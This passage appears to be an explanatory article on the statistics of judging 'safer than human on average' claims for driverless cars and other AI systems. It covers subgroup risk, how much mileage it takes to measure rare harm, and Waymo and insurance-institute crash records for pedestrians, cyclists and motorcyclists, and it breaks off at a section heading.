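# "Safer than humans on average": judging the claim when the remaining harm falls on particular groups

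## What a "better than human" safety claim says

Companies that build driverless cars, medical AI and content moderation software often defend the use of these products by saying that they make fewer mistakes than human drivers, doctors or moderators. This is an average-case safety claim, which holds that a system causes less harm per unit of use than whatever it is compared with, averaged over all people and conditions. Such a claim can be true even if one group of people gains little from the system or ends up in more danger than before.

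Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. This figure doesn't show who is harmed in the remaining crashes, or whether the cars are no safer than human drivers for some groups of people. Waymo also publishes results by city, by type of crash, and for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not by age or skin tone.

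### The four parts of a claim

A "better than human" safety claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies a harm, an exposure, a human baseline and a population to average over.

A safety claim covers only the harms that the claimant chooses to count. Waymo counts each crash once and grades it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car. This is sensible because counting only passengers' injuries would miss the people whom the car hits. But the measure counts crashes, not injured people, and a crash that disables a child counts the same as one that disables an adult. Medical claims involve a wider choice of harms. A missed cancer and a false alarm are both harms, and a system can do better than doctors on one and worse on the other.

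Exposure is the amount of use over which the harm accumulates, such as miles driven, patients screened or posts checked. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and only rates allow a fair comparison, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will roughly double its crashes without driving any worse. CDC's epidemiology lesson *Measures of Risk* adds that the denominator should include only those who could suffer the harm (for ovarian cancer, women). The two rates being compared must also use the same units. Waymo gives an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, or one crashed car per 100 miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed cars per mile with a city's crashes per mile therefore makes the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

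The human baseline is the rate of harm among the people the system is compared with. The rate ratio is the system's rate divided by this baseline. As *Measures of Risk* explains, a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a lower ratio means less harm in the group in the numerator, which here is the system. Waymo's 95% reduction is a rate ratio of about 0.05. The baseline is partly a matter of choice. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that excluding drunk drivers, to compare the car with a sober person, is a policy decision. That decision changes the ratio even though the car is the same.

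The population is the part of the claim that people most often forget, because an average doesn't show how much each group counts toward it. In the CDC lesson's example, Florida's 2002 death rate was 1,005.7 per 100,000 people and Alaska's was 472.2, which makes Alaska look twice as safe. But Alaskans were much younger. Alaska had the higher death rate in seven of the 13 age groups, and once statisticians gave both states the same mix of ages, its overall rate was very slightly higher (794.1 against 787.8).

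### Two groups and three patterns

An invented example shows what the average can hide. In a population of a million people, 900,000 belong to group A and 100,000 to group B. In the year before a system is introduced, the harm it is meant to reduce kills 60 people in A and 40 in B. B's risk is therefore 40 per 100,000 and A's is about 6.7, a sixfold difference that existed before the system. The table shows three possible outcomes for the following year. The deaths in it are the residual harm, which is the harm that still occurs with the system in use.

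| | Before | Equal gains | Unequal gains | Risk transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in A | 60 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths in B | 40 | 16 | 30 | 45 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| B's share of deaths | 40% | 40% | 75% | 82% |
| Rate ratio, everyone | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rate ratio, A | – | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rate ratio, B | – | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

With equal gains, both groups' risk falls by the same proportion. With unequal gains, both groups are safer, but A's risk falls by five-sixths and B's by only a quarter. A risk transfer lowers total harm but raises the risk to some identifiable group. In this example, total deaths drop by 45%, but members of B are 12.5% more likely to die than before.

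A developer could accurately announce "60% fewer deaths" for either of the first two outcomes. The headline for the risk transfer is slightly less impressive, but a reader could not tell from "45% fewer deaths" that one person in ten is now worse off.

The risk transfer also shows why the population matters. If each person's risk stays as it is in that column but the system moves to a town where B makes up half of the people, total deaths fall by about 1%. Where B makes up 60%, they rise by about 3%. The system has the same effect on each kind of person in all three places, but the average-case claim is true by a wide margin in the first, barely true in the second and false in the third. A developer who starts in places where few members of B live will get the favorable result first, possibly without intending to.

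### A group's share of the harm and its risk

In the unequal-gains column, B's risk fell from 40 per 100,000 to 30, but its share of the deaths rose to three in four because A's deaths fell faster. A newspaper could report that share correctly, and many readers would wrongly conclude that the system had made things worse for B. The CDC lesson warns of the same mistake with causes of death, where a low death rate from one cause raises the percentage due to every other cause, even if people aren't dying of those causes more often.

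Group size can mislead in the same way. *Measures of Risk* works through a 2002 chickenpox outbreak among Oregon schoolchildren, of whom 152 had been vaccinated and only seven had not. Vaccinated children made up 18 of the 21 who fell ill, but their risk was 12%, compared with 43% for the unvaccinated. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes also make up a larger share of the remaining injury crashes, about half compared with about a sixth for human drivers, although Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile.

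So "most of the remaining victims belong to group B" does not prove that B was made worse off. It isn't worthless either. If the mix of people exposed to the harm has stayed the same, a line of arithmetic connects the two:

B's rate ratio = overall rate ratio × (B's share of harm after ÷ B's share before)

The formula gives 0.40 × (75 ÷ 40) = 0.75 for the unequal gains and 0.55 × (82 ÷ 40), or about 1.13, for the risk transfer. The only input that developers tend not to give is B's share of the harm before the system was introduced.

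It also limits how much B's risk can rise. B's share can never exceed 100%, so B's rate ratio can never exceed the overall ratio divided by B's earlier share. If total deaths fall by 60%, a group that used to suffer 40% of them cannot be worse off, even if it suffers all the remaining deaths. With a 95% reduction, the same holds for any group that used to suffer more than 5% of the harm. This is a point in favour of very large average gains that critics of such claims sometimes overlook. But a group that used to suffer a small share of the harm can still end up worse off. If wheelchair users had suffered 1% of the harm before and 30% of what was left after a 95% reduction, their risk would have risen by half.

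Koopman and Widen imagine a case in which road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Here the children's share of the remaining deaths is enough to show that their risk has risen greatly, because they made up far less than half of all road deaths before.

All of this depends on exposure staying the same. If older people stop crossing the street because they are afraid of driverless cars, fewer of them will die there, and they will appear safer in the figures for a reason unrelated to how the cars drive.

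### Ratios and differences

Even the label "unequal gains" is ambiguous. In that column, A's risk fell by the larger proportion, but B's fell by the larger amount, 10 deaths per 100,000 people compared with about 5.6 for A. B's risk was six times A's before the system and is 27 times A's afterwards, yet the difference between them has narrowed from about 33 deaths per 100,000 to about 29. Someone could therefore accurately quote the ratio to show that the system widened inequality, or the difference to show that it narrowed it.

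The choice between reporting a ratio and reporting a difference can change what people believe. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students death rates for two invented populations before and after a health programme. In some of the scenarios the difference between the populations shrank while the ratio grew, as happens here. Looking at the death rates alone, about a third of the students thought that inequality had increased. Half of the students then saw a graph of the ratio and the other half a graph of the difference, with the death rates still in view. Now 70% of those who saw the ratio said that inequality had increased, compared with 25% of those who saw the difference. The sample was small and the diseases were fictional, so the exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere.

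Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), who studied health gaps between rich and poor in 43 developing countries, note in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* that researchers have not agreed on whether relative or absolute measures are more meaningful. Giving each group's rate before and after avoids most of the trouble, since a reader can work out either measure from those four numbers. Risk transfer is easier to identify than unequal gains, because an increase in B's rate is an increase on any scale.

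### Which groups count

Any set of victims has something in common if one looks hard enough, so the groups have to be chosen without using the list of victims. There are two reasonable grounds for singling out a group in advance. The system might plausibly work differently for its members, or they might encounter it under different conditions from everyone else.

Age, disability, skin tone and language matter mostly for the first reason. A child is a smaller target for a camera than an adult, and a person in a wheelchair moves differently from a person on foot. Software that judges skin lesions may have learned mostly from pictures of pale skin, and software that flags abusive posts may have learned mostly from standard English and misread a dialect. Testing is needed to find out whether any of this happens in a given system. Neighbourhood matters mainly for the second reason, since it affects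 whose streets the cars use and which clinics get the software. Road-user type matters for both. A pedestrian looks different from a car to the sensors, and has no seat belt, airbag or bodywork for protection in a collision.

Koopman and Widen give a longer list for road traffic, which includes road workers, people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing, and historically disadvantaged groups. People belong to some of these groups more permanently than to others. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so extra safety in the car may partly offset extra danger on foot. But a risk that follows skin tone always falls on the same people.

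### Three questions to ask

The harm to a particular group may be too rare to measure reliably. In the example, B's deaths went from 40 to 45, and the table treats that as a real change, but a real difference of five deaths between one year and the next could easily be chance. Any one group has fewer deaths than the whole population, so there may be plenty of data to judge the average but far too little to judge the group that someone is worried about.

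A "better than human" claim depends on which humans the system is compared with, such as average or careful drivers, or general doctors or specialists. A problem that is easier to overlook is that many audits include no humans at all and only compare how a system treats B with how it treats A. A higher error rate for B in such an audit is evidence of a gap between the groups, but not of a risk transfer, because people may have treated B even worse. In the unequal-gains column, B's risk with the system is 27 times A's, but still lower than B's risk without it.

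The claim "safer on average" is compatible with every pattern in the table. It also matters whether the people who bear the remaining harm get anything in return. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi is exposed to its risks, benefits from the ride and chose to take it. A pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi is also exposed to its risks, but may never have ridden in one and had no part in the decision to put it on that street.

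## How much use it takes to measure rare harm

Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every five million miles. A driverless fleet could therefore cover millions of miles without seriously hurting anyone even if it were no safer than they are. A clean record is good evidence that the fleet is safer only if human drivers would be unlikely to go that far without a serious-injury crash. The distance needed is many times longer for a group that suffers only a small share of the crashes.

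### Clean records and the rule of three

Suppose that n patients have an operation and none of them comes to harm. If the true risk is p, each patient has a 1 − p chance of escaping harm, and the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)^n, provided that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

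Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule is close even for small samples. For 20 patients, it gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%.

Eypasch (1995), *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. None of the published series it examined included a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

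An upper limit is the highest rate of harm that fits the data, not an estimate of the rate, so the limits for separate groups can't be added to get the limit for the whole population. If a fleet drives n miles without harming anyone, the limit on harm to each of ten groups is 3/n. Adding the ten limits gives 30/n, but the limit for the whole population is also 3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should use everything they know about a risk instead of trying to be conservative. That is good advice when the knowledge is sound, but it gives a developer who is already convinced that the product is safe a lot of room to assume that the risk is low.

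### Counts, intervals and power

Once some harm has occurred, the rule of three no longer applies, but the Poisson distribution does. It gives the probability of each possible count of events when the events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average count is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is:

e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−μ), which equals 5% when μ is 3, so the rule of three is a special case.

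An exact 95% Poisson confidence interval contains every average that is reasonably compatible with the count. If the true average were at the lower end, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same holds at the upper end for a count at least as low. A count of 3 gives an interval from 0.6 to 8.8, a count of 10 gives 4.8 to 18.4, and a count of 100 gives 81 to 122. For a count of 0, the upper end is 3.7 rather than 3 because the rule of three puts the whole 5% error at one end. In the earlier invented example, the interval for group B's 45 deaths runs from 33 to 60, which includes the previous year's 40 deaths.

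Waymo computes its intervals this way. Its page shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference. Suppose a regulator passes a fleet only if it has no deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause three on average. A fleet as safe as human drivers passes 5% of the time, as intended. But a fleet with half the human death rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate still fails about one time in four.

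### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars to find out whether developers could prove them safe by test-driving them before release. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

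That calculation assumes that the cars kill nobody. For cars that sometimes do, Kalra and Paddock used this formula, in which H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate:

miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The formula gives 11 billion miles for cars that are 20% safer than people and 215 billion miles for cars that are 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the 20% case, but that figure leaves out the 0.842, so a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

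The numbers are correct given the assumptions, but most of the assumptions make the required mileage look smaller than it is. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen. They say that allowing for this uncertainty would raise the mileage. Their rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the mileage further.

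The formula also breaks down for very large improvements. It relies on a bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected count is above 30. For cars more than about 74% safer than people, it gives fewer than the 275 million miles that even a perfect car would need.

The required distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls from 275 million miles to 64 million. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when a car's sensors or software fall short without anything being broken, includes the same calculation for automatic emergency braking. Its example uses 67% confidence, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). That replaces the 3 in the rule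 of three with 1.1, which cuts the required distance by nearly two-thirds without making the car any safer.

Driving 275 million miles before release seemed impossible in 2016, and it probably still is. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles with no human driver, but as a taxi service. The RAND argument still holds for testing before release, but a company can now gather the evidence afterwards, on public streets.

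### Why a large improvement shows up sooner

Suppose a fleet has driven as many miles as it would take human drivers to cause 100 deaths. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 10, its square root. A fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 80 deaths, a gap of roughly twice the usual chance variation. A fleet that is 5% safer would cause about 95, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, but chance variation grows only with their square root, so detecting a 5% improvement takes about 16 times as many miles as detecting a 20% improvement.

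The table gives roughly how many miles a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. The calculations use exact Poisson probabilities instead of the RAND formula. The baselines are 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles and the RAND death rate.

| True reduction in harm | Serious-injury crashes, everyone | Serious-injury crashes, a group with 5% of them | Deaths, everyone | Deaths, a group with 5% of them |
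|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 700 million | 14 billion | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| 50% | 97 million | 1.9 billion | 1.8 billion | 36 billion |
| 80% | 31 million | 630 million | 580 million | 12 billion |
| 95% | 15 million | 300 million | 275 million | 5.5 billion |

The last row matches the rule of three because a fleet that is 95% safer would most likely have no events over those distances.

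The amount of human data matters much less for driving. Waymo compared 34 of its crashes in which an airbag deployed, over 71 million miles, with hypothetical human populations of different sizes. Once the human data covered more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly changed the uncertainty interval.

Comparing two small samples is harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts for testing whether language models give harmful answers. If a model answers 1% of prompts unsafely and a new version halves that rate, the chance of detecting the improvement is between 15% and 59%, depending on the set. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per version, roughly twice as many as if the testers already knew the old version's exact rate. Putting a ceiling on one model's rate is easier. By the rule of three, if none of 520 prompts gets an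 unsafe answer, the rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

### The same arithmetic for a group

If a group suffers 5% of the serious-injury crashes that human drivers cause, its baseline is 0.01 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.2 for everyone together. The rule of three then requires 300 million miles without a serious injury to anyone in the group, compared with 15 million for everyone together. A group that suffers 1% of the crashes requires 1.5 billion miles. For deaths, a 5% group requires 5.5 billion. Waymo's 271 million miles would not quite be enough to show that a 5% group is no worse off in serious-injury crashes, even if nobody in the group had been in one.

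That is the easiest thing to show about the group. Showing that its risk has at least halved would take 600 million clean miles, and showing that it has fallen by the full 95% would take 6 billion.

These figures measure harm to the group per mile the fleet drives, not the risk to a member of the group each time they cross a road. That risk depends on how often members of the group meet the cars.

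### Software updates and shared faults

All of this assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who makes this point about the RAND report. Strigini still thinks the report's conclusion is right if the only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

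Driverless cars' software changes, so a fleet's full record may not apply to the current version. Suppose a fleet has a clean record over 300 million miles, but ten successive versions of the software drove 30 million miles each. The record is long enough for a 5% group if all ten behave alike, but if only the current version counts, the upper limit is 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles, ten times the group's baseline. Pooling the versions is reasonable when each is at least as good as the last, but an update could improve the average while making the cars worse at noticing one kind of pedestrian. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, think that repeating a full road test before every update would probably be unaffordable.

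Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose partly counting evidence gathered before operating conditions changed. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving. An assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000 driving situations, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method finds the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. With these numbers, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. The ratio depends on the assessor's beliefs, and the method doesn't yet cover software changes. But it is more reasonable than counting old miles in full or discarding them.

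A second problem is that the cars in a fleet share their software. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but a single software fault can affect every car at once, which breaks the Poisson assumption that events are independent. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 500 million miles and kills 20 people each time. The average death rate is 4 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. Yet the fleet has a 58% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death and passing the RAND test.

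Rare situations cause similar trouble even without a shared fault. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 million miles of testing. Koopman and Wagner point out that such situations can be common when taken together. If there were 50, a fleet would meet one about every two million miles. They are likely to include encounters with members of a small group who are in unusual places or doing unusual things.

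### Missing data on exposure

Comparing a group's risk with its baseline requires knowing how often human drivers harm its members in the same places. Police records may show this for pedestrians, but they are less likely to show it for wheelchair users or people with dark skin. If a group's share of the baseline could be anything from 3% to 8%, the distance needed without harm to its members ranges from about 500 million miles down to 190 million.

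Data on exposure is often harder to find than data on harm. Waymo says that crash records can identify some subsets of drivers, such as drunk ones, but that mileage data usually can't be broken down that way. For people outside the car, the right measure of exposure would be something like the number of street crossings, which is rarely available for a whole city, let alone for one group within it.

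Records can also be too coarse to support a claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to step in when a car's planned move looks dangerous. It can fail by stepping in needlessly (a false positive) or by failing to step in when needed (a false negative). Salako and Muhammad find that if the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A crash log that leaves out who was hurt probably creates a similar problem for judging harm to particular groups, though their study doesn't cover that case.

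### Testing many groups

If an auditor tests 20 groups for increased risk and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if no group is worse off (1 − 0.95^20, if the tests are independent). The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 tests, which leaves each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a real increase in a group then takes roughly twice as much data from that group.

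*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find groups of patients for whom two prediction models disagree, and it corrects for the number of groups. Only the broad group of heart patients had enough data for a clear result. A smaller group, defined by age and a heart diagnosis, had a high estimate, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify the group as a priority.

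Correcting for many tests makes sense for a scientist who doesn't want to publish a fluke. In safety work, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed harm leaves people in danger. An auditor could use a loose threshold to choose which groups to look at and then test those groups strictly on new data, though this takes more time and more miles.

### Ways to manage with less data

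Milder harms are more common than deaths, so they take less driving to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles for deaths, 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Near misses are more frequent still. But the rate of the milder outcome has to rise and fall with the rate of the serious one, both for the new system and for the group in question. A bump that dents a car can break a pedestrian's leg, so if minor crashes fall mostly because fewer cars are dented, that is weak evidence that pedestrians are safer.

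ISO 21448 allows a related shortcut. If one needless braking in a hundred injures someone, a tester can aim for a needless-braking rate a hundred times higher than the acceptable injury rate, which takes about a hundredth of the test distance. But the tester needs evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure, and it may not be the same for everyone. Sudden braking is probably more dangerous for a motorcyclist following behind than for a lorry driver. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the car-parts maker Continental funded, assessed ten ways of reducing test mileage, including this one. They found shortcomings in all of them and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

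Another option is partial pooling, in which a hierarchical model estimates all the groups together and pulls each group's result towards what is typical, most strongly for groups with the least data. Suppose that rate ratios across groups cluster around 0.2, and that the model gives this pattern as much weight as ten expected crashes. A group with two crashes expected at the human rate and two actual crashes has a raw ratio of 1, but the model's estimate is 0.33. A group with 50 expected and 50 actual crashes has the same raw ratio, but its estimate is 0.87.

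Partial pooling gives better estimates on average, because most extreme results in small groups are due to chance. But it also makes a small group that really is at greater risk look more like everyone else, which can hide the very group an audit is meant to find. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this kind of model to testing AI systems by subgroup, using methods survey statisticians developed for small areas, and adds a way to check the error of whichever estimate the analyst chooses. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, lists borrowing information across groups "without erasing rare groups" among the field's recurring problems. An auditor can partly protect against hiding a high-risk group by publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

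A regulator could also require less evidence by using a non-inferiority test, which is common in medical trials. Such a test checks whether a system is worse than the baseline by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the regulator accepts a rate ratio of up to 1.25 for a 5% group, the clean distance required falls from 300 million miles to 240 million. If it accepts a doubling of risk, 150 million is enough. The distance falls only because the regulator tolerates more possible harm to the group, so choosing the margin is an ethical decision as much as a statistical one.

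Each group needs its own margin. A margin of 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles is only a tenth of the overall baseline, but it would allow the rate for a 5% group to triple, from 0.01 to 0.03. Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that the system is worse, and for a small group it usually means there isn't enough data. Someone then has to decide whether deployment goes ahead in the meantime.

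In practice, developers often release a system before they have enough evidence that it is safe, and gather the rest by monitoring it after release. Koopman and Wagner defend this, provided that developers have good reason to expect the system to be safe and respond to near misses without waiting for deaths. Monitoring needs sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks, because a developer who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops at the first good result will pass unsafe systems too often. According to Betschinske and colleagues, though, sequential tests don't shorten the minimum distance unless the tester accepts failing most of the systems that are good enough.

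Monitoring also exposes the group to the risk while the data accumulate. If a fleet doubled the risk to a 5% group, an ordinary test at 95% confidence, using serious-injury crashes alone, would need about 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then the cars would have been in about 18 such crashes involving members of the group, nine more than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

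## Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo has published the longest crash record of any driverless fleet. It covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo's term for miles with no human driver in the car, on ordinary streets in five American cities up to June 2026. Waymo takes the crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties. Waymo's cars had three crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. This is a 95% reduction, with an exact 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio of 0.01 to 0.15. Waymo's cars had 183 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had.

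The other main record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. They counted 64 crashes serious enough for police to have heard about, compared with about 203 expected for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40). The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

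These records overlap because the Institute's 50 million miles are part of Waymo's 271 million. The Institute's study also uses Waymo's mileage data and the crash reports Waymo wrote for NHTSA, so it is best read as an outside check on how Waymo counts crashes and chooses its baseline.

### How the Institute coded the crash reports

Until June 2025, NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that most drivers wouldn't report. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts for this mismatch by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and by raising the human injury count to allow for unreported cases. Teoh and colleagues address it by reading the crash reports instead.

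The analysis started with 1,692 filings from all companies, which came to 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. About a quarter of these were dropped because they happened off public roads, because a person was driving, or because they weren't really crashes, as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. For the remaining 736, each author judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two votes out of three settled a case, and the authors discussed the rest. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain usually didn't if the person then left the scene.

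The study counted both the 80 incidents judged reportable and the 79 judged "maybe", which makes the cars look less safe. As a check on these judgments, it also looked at police involvement, which the files mentioned for 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest, so the judgments seem sensible on the whole.

Judgments about which incidents are reportable matter much more for small groups than for the average. Across all companies, 39 incidents involved a pedestrian, and the Institute judged only six reportable. Many of the others were probably trivial, since the federal order required a report of any contact with a vulnerable road user (someone without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian or cyclist). But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to code a larger set of the same reports, with a written rule that any collision with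 a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider is reportable. On comparable incidents, the overall shares classed as reportable are fairly close, at 27% under Jang's rule and 22% under the Institute's judgments, but the two approaches differ greatly for pedestrians.

The Institute's comparison excludes scooter riders because police data don't identify them. Four of the ten incidents with scooters and similar devices were judged reportable, a higher proportion than for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

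### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

The table compares the groups. The expected numbers are how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals for Waymo's record use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known.

| | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles: crashes (expected) | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Waymo, 271 million miles: injury crashes (expected) | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
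|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64 (203) | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | 183 (1,024) | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Pedestrians | 1 (4.2) | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 (93) | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Cyclists | 3 (2.5) | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 (65) | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 (2.5) | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 (43) | 0.19 (0.08–0.37) |

The Institute's cyclist ratio of 1.19 is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had two or three. The interval runs from a 62% reduction in risk to nearly four times the risk. Even with no cyclist crashes, the study could not have shown that Waymos were safer for cyclists, because the rule of three would still have put the upper limit at about 1.2. The pedestrian ratio is just as fragile, since it would have doubled if one more incident had been judged reportable.

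In Waymo's longer record, all three intervals lie well below 1, and the additional miles are only part of the reason. Mileage rose a little over fivefold, but expected cyclist crashes rose 26-fold, from 2.5 to 65. The rest of the increase comes from the baseline. Waymo's figure for human drivers' cyclist crashes per mile is nearly five times the Institute's, even though it counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo adds unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while the Institute averages police reports over whole urban areas.

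*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles, hardly more than the Institute did, and already found statistically significant reductions for all three groups. Waymo's summary of the paper, *New Study*, puts the reductions at 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, compared with 93%, 86% and 82% in the current figures. The extra miles narrowed the confidence intervals and showed that the results were stable, but with Waymo's baseline the reductions were clear much earlier.

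If the Institute's human rates applied to all 271 million miles, the ratio would be 0.31 (0.12 to 0.63) for pedestrians, 0.66 (0.30 to 1.25) for cyclists and 0.58 (0.25 to 1.15) for motorcyclists. This test is harsh on Waymo because it compares every injury the company reported, including some that police never heard about, with police reports from whole urban areas, including suburbs. The reduction for pedestrians is still statistically significant. The results for cyclists and motorcyclists still suggest lower risk, but they are no longer statistically significant. Waymo's baseline is probably more accurate for the streets its cars use, so cyclists are probably safer around Waymos than around human drivers. The size of the difference is much less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

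Kusano and colleagues also report no statistically significant increase in any of their 11 crash types. This is reassuring for common types but means little for rare ones, because the study had so little power to detect an increase in them.

### Empty cars

Driverless cars often have nobody in them. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their comparison were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, so part of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from carrying fewer people rather than from safer driving.

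Jang estimated how much of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars, using federal reports from all companies and a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. For occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. As a rough correction, if Waymo's empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, its rate ratio for injury crashes would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.18, which is still a 72% reduction. This comparison is also imperfect, because a car with a passenger may take different routes at different times from a car returning to its depot.

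Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down 82%. This is a good argument, and it suggests that most of the reduction comes from fewer violent crashes.

Empty cars hardly affect the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, because the injured person is nearly always outside the car. The figures for these groups are therefore more trustworthy than the overall average in this respect.

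Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real public benefit. But if robotaxis add traffic, that benefit could shrink or reverse.

### Crashes in which someone else hits the car

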